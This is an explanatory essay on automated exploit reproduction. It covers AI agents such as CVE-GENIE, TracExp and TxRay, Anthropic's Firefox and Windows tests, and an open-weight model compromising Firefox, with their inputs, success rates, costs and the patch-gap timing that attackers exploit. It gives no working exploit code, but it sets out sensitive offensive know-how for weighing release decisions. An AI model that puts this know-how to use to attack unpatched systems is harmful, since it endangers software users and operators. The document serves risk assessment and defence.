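# The dual-use risk of automated exploit reproduction

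## What exploit reproduction is and why it has two uses

Exploit reproduction means rebuilding a working demonstration of a known software flaw or attack. It starts from a public record, such as a catalogue entry, a security notice or the traces of a past theft, and ends with code that triggers the flaw on demand. Software makers, security firms and researchers have long done this by hand. Research groups have now automated it with agents, which are AI models that work through a task in steps using tools such as a command line. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents CVE-GENIE, which reproduced exploits for 428 of 841 recent flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each. *TxRay* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reconstructs thefts from blockchain finance. The output helps people who repair software, but it can also save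 attackers work, so anyone who builds such a tool has to decide whether to publish it, and in what form.

### From a flaw to an attack

Lantern is an invented program that museums use to open archived photographs. A researcher notices that a certain kind of damaged file makes Lantern crash and traces the crash to a mistake in how the program handles memory. She has found a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines the term more broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", which also covers insecure settings and components that are sound separately but insecure together. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988.

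For now the flaw is a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about or that has no fix yet. People use the term loosely. Red Hat, a company that maintains Linux software, defines it both as a flaw that is public but has no patch and as one that nobody has published.

The researcher writes privately to Lantern's maintainers and attaches the damaged file. Both sides agree to keep the flaw private for sixty days, a period called an embargo. Reporting a flaw privately to the maintainer and publishing it after a fix or an agreed date is called coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as the embargo lengthens and more parties join. Someone else may also find the same flaw independently before the embargo ends.

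The maintainers first open the file in their own copy of Lantern, which crashes. The file is a proof of concept (PoC), meaning code or input that shows someone can trigger a vulnerability, often only by causing a crash. The maintainers then write a fix, release a new version and announce the flaw.

The announcement comes with a CVE entry, the public record of one known vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*, each record contains an identifier, a brief description and references to reports and advisories. Authorised organisations, often the software's own makers, assign the identifiers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), they are to assign one whether or not a fix is available. Lantern's entry links to a fix but leaves out the damaged file.

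Lantern's flaw is now an N-day, a public vulnerability with a fix that some systems have not installed. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on the systems that need it. With open-source software, the gap can open before users can install the fix, because the corrected code appears in a public repository first. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 fixes to the Firefox browser and found a median of 19 days between the fix and the release that contained it.

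One museum never updates an old computer in its storeroom. Months later, a stranger compares Lantern's code before and after the fix and uses the difference to build a new file that crashes the old version. He has reproduced the flaw without seeing the researcher's file. After more work he has an exploit, which is code that turns a vulnerability into a real gain for its user, such as control of a machine or theft of funds. He sends the museum a photograph containing the exploit, and when a volunteer opens it on the storeroom computer, the stranger copies the donor records. Real cases have followed this course on a far larger scale. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft issued the relevant fix.

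Turning a PoC into an exploit is a large step. Xiao and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic gave several of the company's models the 18 Firefox fixes and asked first for a crash and then for an exploit. Claude Mythos Preview produced PoCs for 14 fixes and exploits for eight, while Claude Opus 4.8 produced 11 PoCs and only two exploits. The tests ran against the component that executes web pages' code, outside the full browser, so even the working exploits were not complete attacks on a Firefox user.

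### Finding, reproducing and attacking

News about AI and hacking tends to run together three kinds of work that differ a good deal in difficulty and in consequence.

Someone reproducing a known vulnerability already knows that it exists, usually knows which version is affected, and often has the fix as well. By contrast, someone looking for a new vulnerability does not know whether there is one to find, and if they find a zero-day, they must decide whom to tell. Reproduction does not uncover a new flaw, but it may produce the first working demonstration of a known one.

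An attack campaign needs more than an exploit. The stranger in the Lantern story also had to learn that the museum used the program, get a file to a volunteer and avoid being noticed by whoever watched the network. Xiao and colleagues write that in real N-day campaigns, finding targets, delivering the exploit and evading detection all take time and resources, but that writing the exploit was historically the step "most bottlenecked by scarce reverse engineering expertise". A reproduction tool therefore leaves much of an attacker's job undone, but it may do the part he would otherwise have had to hire someone for.

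In decentralised finance (DeFi), where programs on a public blockchain hold and lend money, reproducing an exploit is much closer to carrying out an attack. Any participant could have committed the thefts that Wang and colleagues study, using public data and standard interfaces. An attacker doesn't need to find a hidden computer or trick anyone, because the vulnerable program is at a public address and the exploit is a series of ordinary transactions. The original victim is protected from a repeat mostly because the money has gone or the operators have acted, but other programs with the same flaw may still hold funds.

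### Why defenders reproduce attacks, and why it was slow

Lantern's maintainers opened the damaged file because they could not responsibly fix a failure they had not seen. Developers need to reproduce a flaw to find its root cause and write a patch, which Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018) describe as the first reason for reproduction in *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*. Security firms reproduce flaws to judge the threat to their customers, and researchers use known flaws to test tools that detect or block attacks. A report that nobody can reproduce may go unanswered. Facebook's engineers once set aside a report of a flaw that let anyone post on another user's timeline, because it lacked the detail needed to reproduce the flaw. They took notice after someone used it on the chief executive's page.

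The need is more urgent after an attack. Other operators rely on a postmortem, an account of how the attack worked and which flaw allowed it, to learn whether they are exposed. When thieves began draining the DeFi service Balancer on 3 November 2025, automated monitors raised alerts within minutes. According to Wang and colleagues, an account of the mechanism came 2 hours and 44 minutes after the first malicious transactions. The earliest analyses had blamed faulty access controls, but the cause was a rounding error. A defender who acted on those analyses would have checked the wrong part of the code. Rebuilding the attack is the surest way to catch such a mistake, because a reproduction based on the wrong flaw will not work.

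Mu and colleagues measured how much work this took by hand. They collected 368 memory errors in Linux software, reported over 17 years, 291 with a CVE entry and 77 without. Memory errors are mistakes like the one in Lantern, which let an attacker crash a program or gain unauthorised access. Five experienced analysts first worked only from the reports and the pages they linked to, filling gaps with sensible defaults such as an operating system from the year of the report. They counted a reproduction as successful when the program crashed. After about 1,600 hours they had reproduced 202 flaws, or 54.9 per cent. They then used whatever debugging and searching each case required. After another 2,000 hours they had reproduced 95.9 per cent, all but 15 of the flaws.

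That comes to 3,600 hours, or nearly ten for each flaw. Five specialists who already had over 20 published discoveries did the work, and an average programmer would presumably have needed longer. Ullah and colleagues attribute the study to 43 experts, but those 43 people only answered a survey. The work also produced crashes rather than exploits. The sample covers a single family of flaws in software whose source code was available, so the ten-hour figure should not be generalised to all flaws.

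The slowest part of the first phase was setting up a suitable environment and compiling the vulnerable software with the right options. Even with all sources combined, the reports on 95.1 per cent of the flaws lacked at least one piece of information needed to reproduce them. The missing information was usually something an expert could guess, such as how to install the program. More damaging gaps were rarer, with 97 flaws reported without a method for triggering them and 43 without any PoC. The best of the five most cited websites, used alone, let the analysts reproduce only 43.8 per cent of the flaws it covered.

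When a program did not crash, the analysts also could not tell from the failure alone whether the cause was the operating system, a build option, or the PoC itself. They found and corrected errors in 33 PoC files. In one group of cases, the vulnerability report named a version of some standard Linux tools, but the flaws existed only in one distributor's modification of them.

Some of the missing information was left out by oversight or because the writer assumed the reader would know it, and some was left out deliberately. Ullah and colleagues observe that CVE entries exist mainly to tell administrators what to update, and people often keep exploit code confidential on ethical grounds. CERT/CC says in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* that coordinated disclosures typically omit the PoC to slow attackers down. Attackers did face delays. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security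 firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. The tedious work that took defenders 3,600 hours therefore also partly protected them, and a tool that removes that work for defenders also removes it for any attacker who can run the tool.

### Dual use

A technology is dual use when it can be used both to protect and to harm. Wang and colleagues call automated exploit reproduction "a double-edged sword" that can speed up the work of both researchers and attackers. Ullah and colleagues also accept that attackers could misuse CVE-GENIE. They limited their published data to flaws with a public patch, and they write that this prevents attackers from using it. That claim is too strong because a patch protects only the machines that have installed it, as the storeroom computer shows.

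Many dual-use security tools have been in use for decades. A vulnerability scanner, for example, checks computers for known flaws, often by comparing the installed software versions with a list of vulnerable ones. An attacker who scanned the museum's network would learn that one machine ran an old copy of Lantern. That would help him, but he would still need a way to break in. Defenders need only a list of machines to update, which the scanner's maker can give them without giving anyone an attack.

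The maker of a reproduction tool has no such option. TxRay accepts an explanation of a theft only when code based on it repeats the theft on a private copy of the blockchain and passes a set of checks. The proof that the explanation is right is therefore a working attack. Without the attack, the explanation is untested, like the accounts that misled people in the first hours after the Balancer theft.

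The risk of reproducing an exploit varies from case to case. A file that crashes a program is much less useful to an attacker than one that takes control of it, and a demonstration of a flaw that every user has patched is almost useless to them. Where a good exploit is already public, another copy changes little. The useful measure of risk is therefore marginal uplift, which is how much a tool adds to what an attacker could already do.

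### Who has to decide

A tool's developers are the first to decide what to release. They can publish or withhold the paper, the source code, the collected exploits and the records of each run separately. Ullah and colleagues published all four. Reviewers then want enough material to check a result, but they also have to ask who else will use it. Companies that build such systems for their own staff must decide whether to sell them, and to whom.

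AI developers also help decide who can use these tools, often without having built them. CVE-GENIE and TxRay both run on OpenAI models, so OpenAI's rules affect what other people can do with the published code. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can choose gated access, which limits a tool or model to users who have passed a check and accepted conditions. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, gives up that control.

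Any of these people would start by describing exactly what the tool takes in and produces. They would then estimate how much it helps attackers, check that estimate against real attacks, and estimate how much it helps defenders. They could then weigh the arguments for and against release, choose what to publish and for whom, and set a date that fits the law and the customs of the profession.

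## Describing what a reproduction tool takes in and produces

Two reproduction tools with the same success rate can differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker. One may need a damaged file that nobody has published, while the other needs only an identifier from a public catalogue. An assessment of harm should therefore start with what the tool needs as input, what it outputs, how its developers check that it worked, how often it works, what a run costs, and what an attacker would still have to do. Most of this information is in the papers describing the tools, though not always in the abstracts.

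Three published systems serve as examples. CVE-GENIE, by Ullah and colleagues, starts from a CVE entry for open-source software. TracExp, which Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *From Transactions to Exploits*, starts from the record of a DeFi theft. TxRay, which Wang and colleagues published a month later, starts from the same kind of record and also explains the attack. All three ran on OpenAI models from 2025, so the same code would probably do better with a current model.

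### What goes in

A tool's input determines who can use it and how soon. In the Lantern story, a tool that needed only the CVE entry would have helped the stranger on the day of the announcement, while one that needed the researcher's damaged file would not have helped him until somebody published the file.

CVE-GENIE is of the second kind, provided that the software's source code is public. It collects the description, the fix and any advisories (notices in which developers or researchers explain a flaw) from the entry, along with any PoC the advisories contain. It also downloads the last vulnerable version of the software. An attacker willing to take the time could already gather all of this.

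Public records are often incomplete, so Ullah and colleagues tested CVE-GENIE with parts of the record missing. They took 15 flaws that had complete records and that the tool had already reproduced consistently, then removed some of the information and allowed three attempts at each flaw. The tool reproduced 11 without the advisory and its PoC, 10 without the fix, and 9 from the description alone.

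The sample is too small to rank the three conditions, and missing information would presumably matter more for harder flaws. Still, the result weakens the case for leaving the PoC out of a disclosure, since the tool reproduced only four fewer of the 15 flaws without any of the advisory. Missing information did make the work slower and more expensive. In a separate trial on a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library that reads database commands, the tool took nine minutes and cost $0.67 without the advisory. With only the description, it failed once and then succeeded, taking 20 minutes and costing $4.50 in total.

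TracExp and TxRay can only be used after someone has attempted a theft, because their input is the identifier of a transaction from that attempt. Anyone can look up this identifier on a public blockchain. TracExp uses the record of every instruction the transaction executed, so it does not need the source code of the victim's program or the thief's. TxRay starts from one or more transactions and searches for related ones, such as those the thief made to prepare.

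Both tools fail when the starting record leaves out earlier steps of the attack. In about 60 of TracExp's cases, the attack depended on an earlier transaction that was missing from the incident reports. Similarly, for the Balancer theft, TxRay's test set included the transactions in which the thief collected the money but not the step that triggered the flaw, and TxRay did not find it.

### What comes out

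CVE-GENIE works in four stages. It gathers the records, rebuilds the vulnerable software, writes a script that triggers the flaw, and writes a second script that checks whether the first one worked. It saves all of this, including a snapshot of the machine with the vulnerable software installed. The snapshot may be the most useful part for a developer who wants to test a fix, since it spares them the slow work of setting up an environment.

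Ullah and colleagues call every trigger script an exploit, but the scripts vary widely in effect. The one for sqlparse only crashes the library. The one for Lunary, an open-source web application, deletes another user's data without logging in, and the tool produced it in 20 minutes for $1.68. By the usual distinction, the sqlparse script is a proof of concept, while the Lunary script does real damage. An assessor should ask for results sorted by effect, because it is hard to tell from the total of 428 how many scripts an attacker would want.

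In DeFi, nearly every successful reproduction is an exploit, because it takes the money again on a private copy of the blockchain. The two DeFi tools, TracExp and TxRay, differ in what they provide with the code. Su and colleagues state that they do not try to identify the underlying flaw, so a defender who receives TracExp's output must still work out what to repair. TxRay writes and checks an explanation before producing the code.

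A tool can also reproduce a theft with little effort by calling the thief's own program with the numbers he used. This confirms the theft but explains very little, so Wang and colleagues require TxRay to rebuild the attack from scratch. According to the latest revision of their paper, dated 23 February 2026, 98.1 per cent of TxRay's PoCs avoid the thief's addresses, 22.9 percentage points more than in DeFiHackLabs, a volunteer collection of PoCs for past thefts. About half of TxRay's PoCs also avoid copying values from the original attack. In the paper's first version, the count was 53 of 105, compared with 14 in DeFiHackLabs.

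A self-contained PoC explains a theft better than one that depends on the thief's own program, but it is also easier to reuse. It expresses the method in general terms rather than being tied to one theft, so it is a better starting point for attacking other targets.

### How the developers know it worked

*A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called Cve2PoC and sets out three requirements for a valid reproduction. The code must trigger the flaw in the vulnerable version, leave observable evidence, and fail against a patched version. The last requirement catches code that breaks the program for an unrelated reason. Evidence can be hard to find because many attacks cause no crash. For example, a website that leaks its database may return a page that looks normal.

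CVE-GENIE checks its results with a method from hacking competitions. A script runs the attack and releases a secret string only if the attack succeeds. Other AI models then review the logs. This review is needed because some agents that could not install the software built a simplified imitation and attacked that instead. Ullah and colleagues also designed the review to catch agents that insert a flaw into the code themselves. In a test on 15 flaws without the reviewing models, the number of genuine reproductions fell to eight.

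The reviewers are more likely to reject good work than to accept bad work, so the published total probably leaves out some real successes. But the checks that Ullah and colleagues describe all run on the vulnerable version, so they cover the first two of Liu and colleagues' requirements but not the comparison with a patched version.

Checking is easier on a blockchain, where every gain and loss is on record. TracExp accepts a PoC if it reproduces the profit from the original theft. TxRay adds conditions written for each incident, such as requiring the profit to be in the same currency. Two professional security researchers also compared TxRay's explanations with the accepted ones, which makes its result the best supported of the three.

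### How often it works, and at what cost

| System | Cases tried | Verified | Share of all cases | Cost of AI model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-GENIE | 841 | 428 | 51% | $2.77 per case (mean) | 18 minutes per success (mean) |
| TracExp | 321 | 164 | 51% | $0.07 per case (mean) | 4¼ minutes per case (mean) |
| TxRay | 114 | 105 | 92% | $3.16 for the explanation, $1.25 for the PoC (medians) | 29 and 11 minutes (medians) |

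Su and colleagues began with 321 attacks from January 2024 to July 2025. TracExp produced readable code for 300 of them, 279 of those programs compiled, and 164 reproduced the theft, which is 51 per cent of the attacks. The abstract omits that figure and reports that the tool produced PoCs for 93 per cent of incidents, "with 58.78% being directly verifiable". The 58.78 per cent is 164 out of 279, so it leaves out the 42 attacks for which the tool produced no usable program. Someone with a new incident should expect success about half the time.

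Even that figure may be too low for a skilled user, because it counts only fully automatic successes. Su and colleagues took a sample of 20 failed programs and repaired by hand all except those where the testing software itself had failed. Code that would not compile took about five minutes to fix, and code that ran without reproducing the theft took about 20 minutes.

The choice of test cases also affects the rate. On a different set of 38 incidents, which took less effort to analyse, TracExp reproduced 30, or 79 per cent. Su and colleagues estimate that about half of real attacks have no public PoC. Using TracExp, they submitted 33 missing PoCs to a DeFiHackLabs contest in two days, accounting for 38 per cent of its submissions for August 2025.

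CVE-GENIE's 841 cases are flaws in software with public source code, published between June 2024 and May 2025. The models' training data ended before then, so the tool could not have succeeded by remembering a published answer. It had up to three attempts at each flaw. Success varied a good deal with the type of software:

- libraries and frameworks: 163 of 224 flaws
- web applications: 171 of 383
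- desktop applications: 6 of 34
- blockchain software: 1 of 13

The US National Vulnerability Database tracked more than 40,000 flaws in 2025, many of them in products whose source code is secret. An assessor should not apply the 51 per cent figure to flaws in those products.

Ullah and colleagues report that 231 of the tool's 428 successes, or 54 per cent, were on flaws with no public PoC. This is a share of the successes, not the tool's success rate on such flaws, and the paper's figures for that rate are not very consistent. About 49 per cent of the 841 flaws lacked a PoC, which implies that the tool reproduced some 56 per cent of the flaws without one. But in the breakdown for the 25 most common types of flaw, the tool reproduced 43 per cent of those without a PoC and 56 per cent of those with one. By either figure, the tool often produced a PoC where none was public, and it could help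 an attacker most in those cases.

The $2.77 figure appears to be an average over every flaw the tool tried, since successes cost about $2 and failures up to $4. If so, the whole experiment cost about $2,330, or $5.44 for each flaw reproduced. That is still far less than the cost of the ten hours of expert work per flaw that Mu and colleagues recorded, and too little to keep anyone from using the tools.

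TxRay's 92 per cent applies to a narrower class of events. Wang and colleagues began with 120 incidents and removed five frauds by projects' own operators and the theft from the exchange Bybit, which came through a compromised supplier. The remaining 114 were thefts open to anyone. All of them took place after the model's training data ended, and the model had one attempt at each, without web search. The latest revision of the paper gives the same result, 105 of 114. The 92 per cent is only loosely comparable with TracExp's 51 per cent, because the two teams tested on different incidents and set different standards of success.

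An assessor also needs to know whether the ability comes from the tool or the underlying model. Ullah and colleagues gave a single agent running on o3, one of the models CVE-GENIE uses, the same information and software tools, and it reproduced none of the 15 easy flaws. So in 2025, CVE-GENIE's code gave users an ability that access to the model did not. Anthropic's Firefox tests suggest that stronger models may have narrowed that difference since.

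### Where reproduction failed in 2025

The stages of reproduction have to be tested separately to show which one went wrong, because an overall success rate does not reveal this. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did so in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*. They screened 20 existing agents, then ran the best three, each with three different models, on 80 flaws in web software. The best combination, the programming agent OpenHands running on Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 10 per cent of the flaws at the first try and 22.5 per cent within three.

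This agent had more trouble triggering flaws than writing code that ran. When the researchers told it exactly where the flaw was, it wrote a program that ran without errors in 70 per cent of cases, but the program triggered the flaw in only 21.3 per cent. The agent set up a working copy of the software for just 28.8 per cent of the flaws.

Results by type of flaw point to the same obstacle. The agent reproduced 63 per cent of prototype pollution flaws, which occur in JavaScript libraries and need little more than an installed copy of the library. It reproduced no SQL injection flaws, which let a visitor pass commands to a site's database. These are among the best documented web flaws, but reproducing one may require a web server, a database and a user account, and the researchers had barred the agents from using a browser. In a side test on 12 SQL injection flaws, the same agent triggered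 67 per cent when the researchers supplied a login token, 50 per cent when it had to log in by itself, and 8 per cent when it had no login information.

These failures offer less protection than the low scores suggest. An agent that cannot rebuild a website with its database has failed as a reproduction tool, but an attacker does not need a rebuilt site to have a target, because the real one is already running. He would still need a way past the login, and he would have to either practise on the live site, where the owner might notice his mistakes, or build the copy himself.

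The scores may even overstate what the agents could do at the time. Liu and colleagues warn that many of the 80 flaws were public before the models' training ended, so the agents may have remembered some answers. The researchers also left out any project larger than 30 megabytes.

Purpose-built tools did better. CVE-GENIE reproduced 171 of 383 web application flaws (45 per cent), also within three attempts. That is about twice the best score in the web study, although the two sets of flaws differ. Cve2PoC came four months after the web study, from several of the same researchers. It reproduced 82.9 per cent of 387 flaws in packages from npm, the main registry of JavaScript libraries, and 54.3 per cent of 230 flaws in software written in Go, JavaScript and Python. Liu and colleagues report that it beat the best competing system by 11.3 and 20.4 per cent respectively.

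The npm figure describes progress on the kind of software that agents already handled best in 2025, so the 54.3 per cent figure is the better guide to software in general. By early 2026, agents could reproduce flaws in small libraries almost routinely, but they still succeeded with larger systems about half the time.

### What an attacker would still have to do

CVE-GENIE's scripts run against a private copy of the software that the tool installs. An attacker must still find a target, reach it and avoid detection, and the target's settings may differ from the copy's. If a script only causes a crash, an attacker who wants more than that must develop it further.

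CVE-GENIE works only through typed commands, so it cannot reproduce an attack that depends on someone clicking through a web page. It also did poorly with some memory errors, reproducing three of ten flaws in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Attackers have long used this type of flaw to take control of computers.

TracExp and TxRay produce code that runs on a copy of the blockchain from the time of the theft. To use it now, an attacker would usually have to adapt it to another program with the same flaw. Other researchers have begun to automate that step. Wang and colleagues cite PoCShift, which transfers PoCs for past thefts to new targets with similar code.

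### From postmortem to imitation

Wang and colleagues built TxRay to explain thefts, but a section of their paper covers a second use, which they call attack imitation. A transaction on the Ethereum blockchain often waits in a public queue for some seconds before it takes effect. Anyone watching the queue can copy a profitable transaction, name themselves as the recipient, and try to have the copy executed first.

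Traders run programs that do this for profit, copying both ordinary trades and thefts. Rescuers copy a theft to take the money before the thief can and return it to the victim. Another thief can copy an attack to take whatever the first one left or to rob a similar program. The code may be the same in every case, and only the person running it decides where the money goes.

To measure how well TxRay could serve this purpose, Wang and colleagues ran it on 32 Ethereum thefts from August 2021 to July 2022 and compared it with two 2023 systems built for imitation. TxRay produced a working PoC for all 32. STING, which builds counterattacks against thefts it detects, covered 27. APE, which copies profitable transactions from the queue, covered 10 of the 29 for which it had results. The coverage improvements of "15.6% and 65.5%" given in the abstract are differences in percentage points.

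The comparison favors TxRay in several ways. STING and APE were designed to respond almost immediately, because Ethereum adds a new block about every 12 seconds. TxRay could take as long as it needed, and in live use it typically took about an hour to produce a PoC. The thefts also took place before the model's training data ended. Wang and colleagues read the model's reasoning to check that it worked from the blockchain record, but they still advise caution. The five thefts that only TxRay covered include the theft of $624 million from the Ronin Network in March 2022, which is odd because the thieves used stolen keys, and Wang and colleagues say they excluded thefts of that kind.

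As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, TxRay is far too slow to overtake a theft waiting in the queue. TracExp is faster, and Su and colleagues include waiting transactions in its scope, but at just over four minutes it would still be about 20 blocks too late. Neither tool can yet make the rescue that best justifies imitation, though both are fast enough to help a rescuer when a theft continues for hours or leaves money behind. They are also fast enough for a thief who wants to rob a similar program, because he has until its operators learn of the flaw and act.

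## Estimating what the tool adds for an attacker

CVE-GENIE's marginal uplift is what it adds over the best alternative available to the attacker, so its low price per flaw is not enough for an estimate. An estimate also needs evidence on the alternative, which changes every few months as general-purpose AI models improve.

### What an attacker could save

If the stranger who attacked the museum had used a reproduction tool, it might have saved him time by producing his file within hours of Lantern's announcement. It would have saved him money if he would otherwise have paid a specialist, and it would have replaced a skill he lacked if he could not read Lantern's code. He could also have run it on every flaw announced that month in any program the museum used, and picked the easiest way in.

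The value of each saving depends on the attacker. A government's hacking unit already employs specialists, so the tool mostly saves it time and lets it work on more flaws. A beginner gains most from not needing the skill. For N-days, the value of saved time also depends on when the target installs the fix, because the exploit stops being useful then. Cutting the work from ten days to five doesn't help an attacker whose target updates after three days, but it makes the attack possible if the target updates after seven.

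The attacker's alternatives to the tool also vary. Where nobody has published a good exploit, the attacker might hire a specialist, and Google's bounties give some idea of the price. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher with a working exploit, even though it has already fixed the flaw. Criminal buyers may pay more or less.

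The attacker might also give the job to a general-purpose AI model with a few ordinary programming tools. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested AI agents on 15 known flaws ("one-day" is another term for N-day). An agent running on GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87 per cent) when it had the CVE description and one (7 per cent) when it did not. Every other model they tried failed on all 15. At that time an attacker needed both the public description and the best closed model. Newer models can often work from the fix alone, and anyone can download some of them.

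### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

In the June 2026 Firefox test, Xiao and colleagues withheld the advisory and the original reporter's PoC. Each model received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the browser's JavaScript engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and got three attempts at each flaw. A PoC counted only if it crashed the old copy and left the new one running. An exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file that a web page should never be able to reach, and did so only on the old copy.

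Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model at the time, produced the first of its 14 proofs of concept in about 12 minutes and 13 of them within 40 minutes. It produced the first of its eight exploits in just under an hour, 18 days before the release containing the fix, and all eight in roughly 12 hours. The median gap between a fix and its release was 19 days, so an attacker who matched those times would typically have had more than 18 days left to use the exploits.

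These are the fastest successes out of three attempts, and the model seems to have worked on all the flaws at once, so someone working through them one by one would need longer. But the model was fairly reliable. In a separate test with 50 attempts at each of the 18 flaws, Mythos Preview produced a PoC every time for seven of them, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so for one. With a reliable model, an attacker spends less money on failed attempts and less time supervising them.

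Windows is harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Xiao and colleagues tested models on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that Microsoft had fixed in January and February 2026. The models received the compiled program before and after each fix, an automatic reconstruction of its code, and Microsoft's advisory. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of the flaws, the first after 31 minutes and the last within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. It then turned eight of them, at a cost of $15,700, into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

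That works out at about $120 for each PoC and $1,960 for each exploit, so the step from a crash to full control cost roughly 16 times as much as the crash. If the $15,700 does not already include the cost of the PoCs, each exploit cost about $2,240. An attacker interested in one particular flaw would have a 38 per cent chance of success for about $750, which is the exploit cost averaged over all 21 flaws.

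Xiao and colleagues compare these times with the schedule of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations. The service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of enrolled machines and forces a restart only on day 11. An attacker with all 18 PoCs after six hours would have more than six days before the patch reached that many machines. The exploits took longer than the PoCs, but Xiao and colleagues calculate that the model would have finished all eight exploits before any enrolled machine received the update.

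The Windows results also show how cheap exploits can let attackers target more flaws. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced PoCs for 13 of those 14, and a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft rates flaws on the assumption that human researchers develop the exploits. Administrators who use the ratings to decide which patches can wait may therefore leave flaws unpatched that an attacker with a strong model can now afford to try.

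The tests leave out much of a real attack, including the rest of the Firefox browser and every step of a campaign except writing the exploit. The Windows flaws were all local, so an attacker would first need some way to run code on the machine. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards on its public models for the tests, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them than the results suggest. In the Firefox test, the researchers told the model which code change was the security fix, whereas an attacker watching Mozilla's repository would have to find it among many ordinary changes.

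Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person could turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without special expertise. Their own figures are higher, since the Firefox exploits took 12 hours and the Windows ones cost $15,700. The claim about expertise is also untested. Mythos Preview did the expert's part of the work, but only after specialists had prepared the software and the checks, and no beginner tried to do that preparation.

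### An open-weight model against the whole browser

Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners, so few attackers could have had it as an alternative. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026. The researchers, who work with Epoch AI, an organisation that studies and tracks AI progress, designed the experiment to resemble the work of an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources.

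Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that GLM-5.3 had to find the useful fixes itself, because Mozilla describes unshipped security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements. The model received a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. After an initial instruction to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, it worked without help. Its task was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

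An open-weight model successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work. These attacks on the complete browser came less than five months after Anthropic's test on the engine alone.

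The $1,000 figure does not include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, or about $17,000 per version. Part of this paid for a realistic offline copy of the internet as it stood on each release day, which they needed for a fair experiment but an attacker would not need. An attacker starting from nothing would probably pay between $1,000 and $17,000, while one who received a finished set-up would pay close to $1,000.

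The attacks on the most recent versions also went beyond reproducing known flaws, because they combined a published fix with a second, undisclosed flaw. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release, so the method should now be harder to repeat. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about another $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

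### How quickly an ability spreads

Open-weight models usually reach a given level of hacking ability some months after the best closed ones. That delay can be used to estimate roughly when an ability limited to a few companies' customers will be available to everyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put the delay at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, released in June.

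AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or analysing a compiled program, and it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated company networks, where it had to carry out a long series of steps, it matched a model released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. The networks also had no staff watching for intruders.

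Two other groups reached similar estimates from different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a delay of six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Lyptus Research measured a delay of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Six months is a reasonable working figure, though AISI warns that its estimate may not apply to the unusually large improvement that came with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

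An attacker may not have to wait that long. Subtracting Epoch AI's delay from GLM-5.3's August release date would put the model about level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Yet GLM-5.3 compromised Firefox six times, while Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, produced only one exploit in Anthropic's test of Firefox's engine.

The different budgets may explain much of this. Xiao and colleagues stopped each attempt at three million tokens, the small units of text used to measure a model's work, whereas GLM-5.3 could work for two days. Lyptus Research found that the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a person about three hours when it had two million tokens, and tasks that take more than ten hours when it had ten million. An attacker who cannot get the newest model may be able to compensate by letting an older one run longer.

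Running an older or open model for longer is also fairly cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

### What the benchmarks measure

Developers often report how well a new model does on benchmarks, which are standard sets of known flaws. These scores can help an assessor judge what attackers already have, if the benchmark covers the same work as the tool.

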